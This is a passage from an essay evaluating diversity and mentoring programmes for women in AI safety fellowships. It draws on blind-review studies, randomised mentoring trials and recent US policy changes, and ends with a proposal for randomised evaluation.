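A better test would score the same applications with and without names and other identifying details, then compare the gap between men and women. Scores contain more information than a pass or a fail. If the two scores had a correlation of 0.5, a cohort of this size would be enough to detect a change in the gap of about a sixth of the usual spread in scores. A language model already does much of the scoring, so MATS could run that part of the test at very little cost. To find out whether human reviewers react to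 names differently from the model, MATS would need them to score the applications too.

### Blind review in other fields

Astronomers had a similar problem with small numbers when they studied applications to use the Hubble Space Telescope. Women's proposals succeeded less often than men's. The gap was not statistically significant in any single round but became so when analysts pooled three, according to Physics Today's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. In the first round after the telescope's managers hid applicants' names, women had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years of records.

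Johnson and Kirk (2020) found that male reviewers rated women's proposals significantly lower than men's before the change but not after it. Their data covered 15,545 applicants over 16 rounds, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Dual-Anonymization Yields Promising Results*. The result is encouraging, but proposals weren't randomly assigned to the old or new system, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

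A field experiment found no such benefit for women. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, compared reviews with and without authors' names for 530 submissions to a conference on decision-making. Hiding names reduced a disadvantage for Asian first authors. Male first authors were rated slightly higher than women under both systems, especially when reviewers couldn't see names. Differences between individual reviewers mattered far more than anonymity, and only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems. The researchers still recommended anonymous review, and suggested choosing among the best submissions by lottery, according to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025).

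Blind review will probably help women less at MATS than it did at Hubble, because MATS had hardly any gender gap to close. Fellowship applications are also harder to anonymise. Reviewers can judge a plan to observe a galaxy without a CV, but MATS asks about publications and referees, and a mentor may recognise a candidate's work.

The idea of a lottery transfers better. MATS calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy", so choosing at random among candidates with nearly equal scores would lose little. It also concludes that the quality of its fellows depends more on who applies than on how it scores them. Mentors' average ratings did stay almost the same over four cohorts, although mentors may grade each cohort against their expectations. If MATS is right, spending money on finding new applicants would improve cohorts more than revising the scoring again.

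### Trials of mentoring

The evidence for mentoring is stronger because two programmes had more suitable applicants than places and let chance decide who got in.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a two-day workshop held six times between 2004 and 2014. Groups of four or five junior women met one or two senior women in their research area and spent about an hour on each participant's work. The study followed 365 women for four to 14 years. The workshop raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, compared with an average of 74% in the whole sample. It also raised the chance of tenure at one of the world's top 50 economics departments by nine points, compared with an average of 13%.

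The workshop had no detectable effect on whether women got tenure at any institution. Tenure rose at top departments but fell at unranked ones, so the workshop may have changed where women got tenure more than whether they got it. Ginther and colleagues tested nine career outcomes, and a few could look significant by chance. But participants also published more, which makes a real effect more plausible.

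Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women*, studied a mentoring programme with Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women move into technology. Each volunteer mentor chose two candidates, one of whom was picked at random for the programme. Four months after it ended, 42% of the women with mentors had found technology jobs, compared with 29% of those without.

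A second programme had too few mentors for everyone, so participants worked together online on six practical projects that industry experts had helped to design. They could then show these projects to employers. The programme raised the share who found technology jobs from 20% to 28% and cost about $15 a person. Mentoring helped women from smaller towns more than the projects did, which suggests that a cheap online course can't fully replace personal contact.

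The Polish trial also shows that an ordinary success rate can mislead. Only about 15% of the applicants left out of both experiments found technology jobs. Comparing them with the mentored women would have suggested a gain of 27 points, about twice the true effect, because mentors had picked promising applicants. Fellowships' figures on alumni jobs have the same weakness.

Both results apply only partly to AI safety. The junior economists at the workshop already had research posts, so it is a better model for keeping women in the field than for bringing them in. Polish technology companies had many more vacancies than AI safety organisations do. Neither Polish programme clearly raised the share of women who found a new job of any kind, so they mainly changed which jobs women got. AI safety has so few junior posts that a successful programme might likewise change who gets hired without adding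 many researchers. That would satisfy someone who wants a more balanced field, but not someone who only wants a larger one.

### Objections and replies

When Short announced Athena, one reader checked the sources behind it and found them very weak. One source studied a single group project with seven women, and another covered 74 participants in a programme for women in science, without a control group. The reader said it would have been reasonable to justify Athena more simply, on the grounds that some women prefer all-women programmes. Short replied that her interviews mattered more and that she regretted giving the papers so much prominence. The reader was right about the studies. The trials in economics and Poland are better evidence for mentoring, though neither tested whether an all-women programme works better than a mixed one.

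Programmes for one group can also seem unfair to others. A man from a poor family in Lagos may have fewer contacts than a woman at Oxford, but Athena's places are for women and other marginalised genders. In 2025 Magnify opened a round to people of all genders from under-represented groups, including low-income households and poorer countries. This deals with part of the objection but makes the programme less useful to women who want a space of their own. Resentment can also hurt the people a programme is meant to help. *Hubble telescope test inspires changes to combat gender bias* reports researchers' concern that some measures cause a backlash because people think women are getting extra advantages.

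Others worry that diversity work distracts from urgent risks. A second reader of Athena's announcement answered that "we need everyone we can get", so driving away capable women is a problem even for someone who doesn't value diversity for its own sake. BASE argues that safety teams with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes about threats, and that its fellows might otherwise work on making AI more capable. The first claim is plausible but largely untested for catastrophic risks, and BASE hasn't shown what its fellows would otherwise do.

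These programmes mainly use up mentors' time. Twelve mentors who each meet a fellow for an hour a week over two months spend about 100 hours in meetings altogether. That is a modest amount of time if the fellows would otherwise have been lost to the field, but a poor use of scarce supervisors if other programmes would have taken them anyway.

### The American retreat from diversity programmes

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end their diversity programmes and to require contractors and grant recipients to certify that they run none that break anti-discrimination law. Google dropped its hiring targets for under-represented groups the next month, and the National Science Foundation later cancelled many grants for widening participation in science.

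Private donors fund most safety fellowships, so the orders affect fellowships less directly than universities. But private programmes also face legal risks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, an investment firm, from running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women, relying on an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts. An American fellowship that pays stipends and admits people of only one race could face a similar lawsuit. Recruiting through Black universities and professional networks while letting anyone apply would probably be safer.

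The retreat also makes progress harder to measure. By late 2025 Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing their regular figures on staff diversity. If fellowships also stop asking applicants about gender and race, nobody will be able to tell whether their efforts to widen participation are working.

### A minimal way to evaluate a programme

A programme with more good applicants than places can copy the Polish trial at little cost:

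1. Before recruiting, choose one main outcome, such as paid work on AI safety a year after the programme ends.
2. Ask each mentor to name two candidates they would be happy to take, and pick one at random. Tell applicants beforehand that this will happen.
3. Look up everyone in both groups after one year and again after three, using public profiles as well as surveys. The person who classifies the jobs shouldn't know who took part.
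4. Compare the groups as chance first assigned them, even if some people drop out or get in later. In the economics trial, 28 of the 163 women in the control group eventually attended a workshop.
5. Publish the result and the cost, whatever they turn out to be.

A trial would need about 210 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as large as that of Polish mentoring. Athena, with 13 fellows a round, would need about 16 rounds to fill one group. Magnify has almost enough mentees in a single year, but it would have to choose an outcome that suits people working on different causes. Smaller programmes could agree to measure the same outcome and pool their data, with each still selecting at random among its own candidates.

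The result would also let donors compare costs. An effect of 13 percentage points means one extra person in the field for about every eight participants. If BASE's training worked that well, each extra researcher would cost roughly $90,000 under its original fellowship budget and $10,000 under the cheaper plan. The cheaper plan may well have a smaller effect, but it would still produce more researchers per dollar unless its effect were less than about a ninth as large as the fellowship's.
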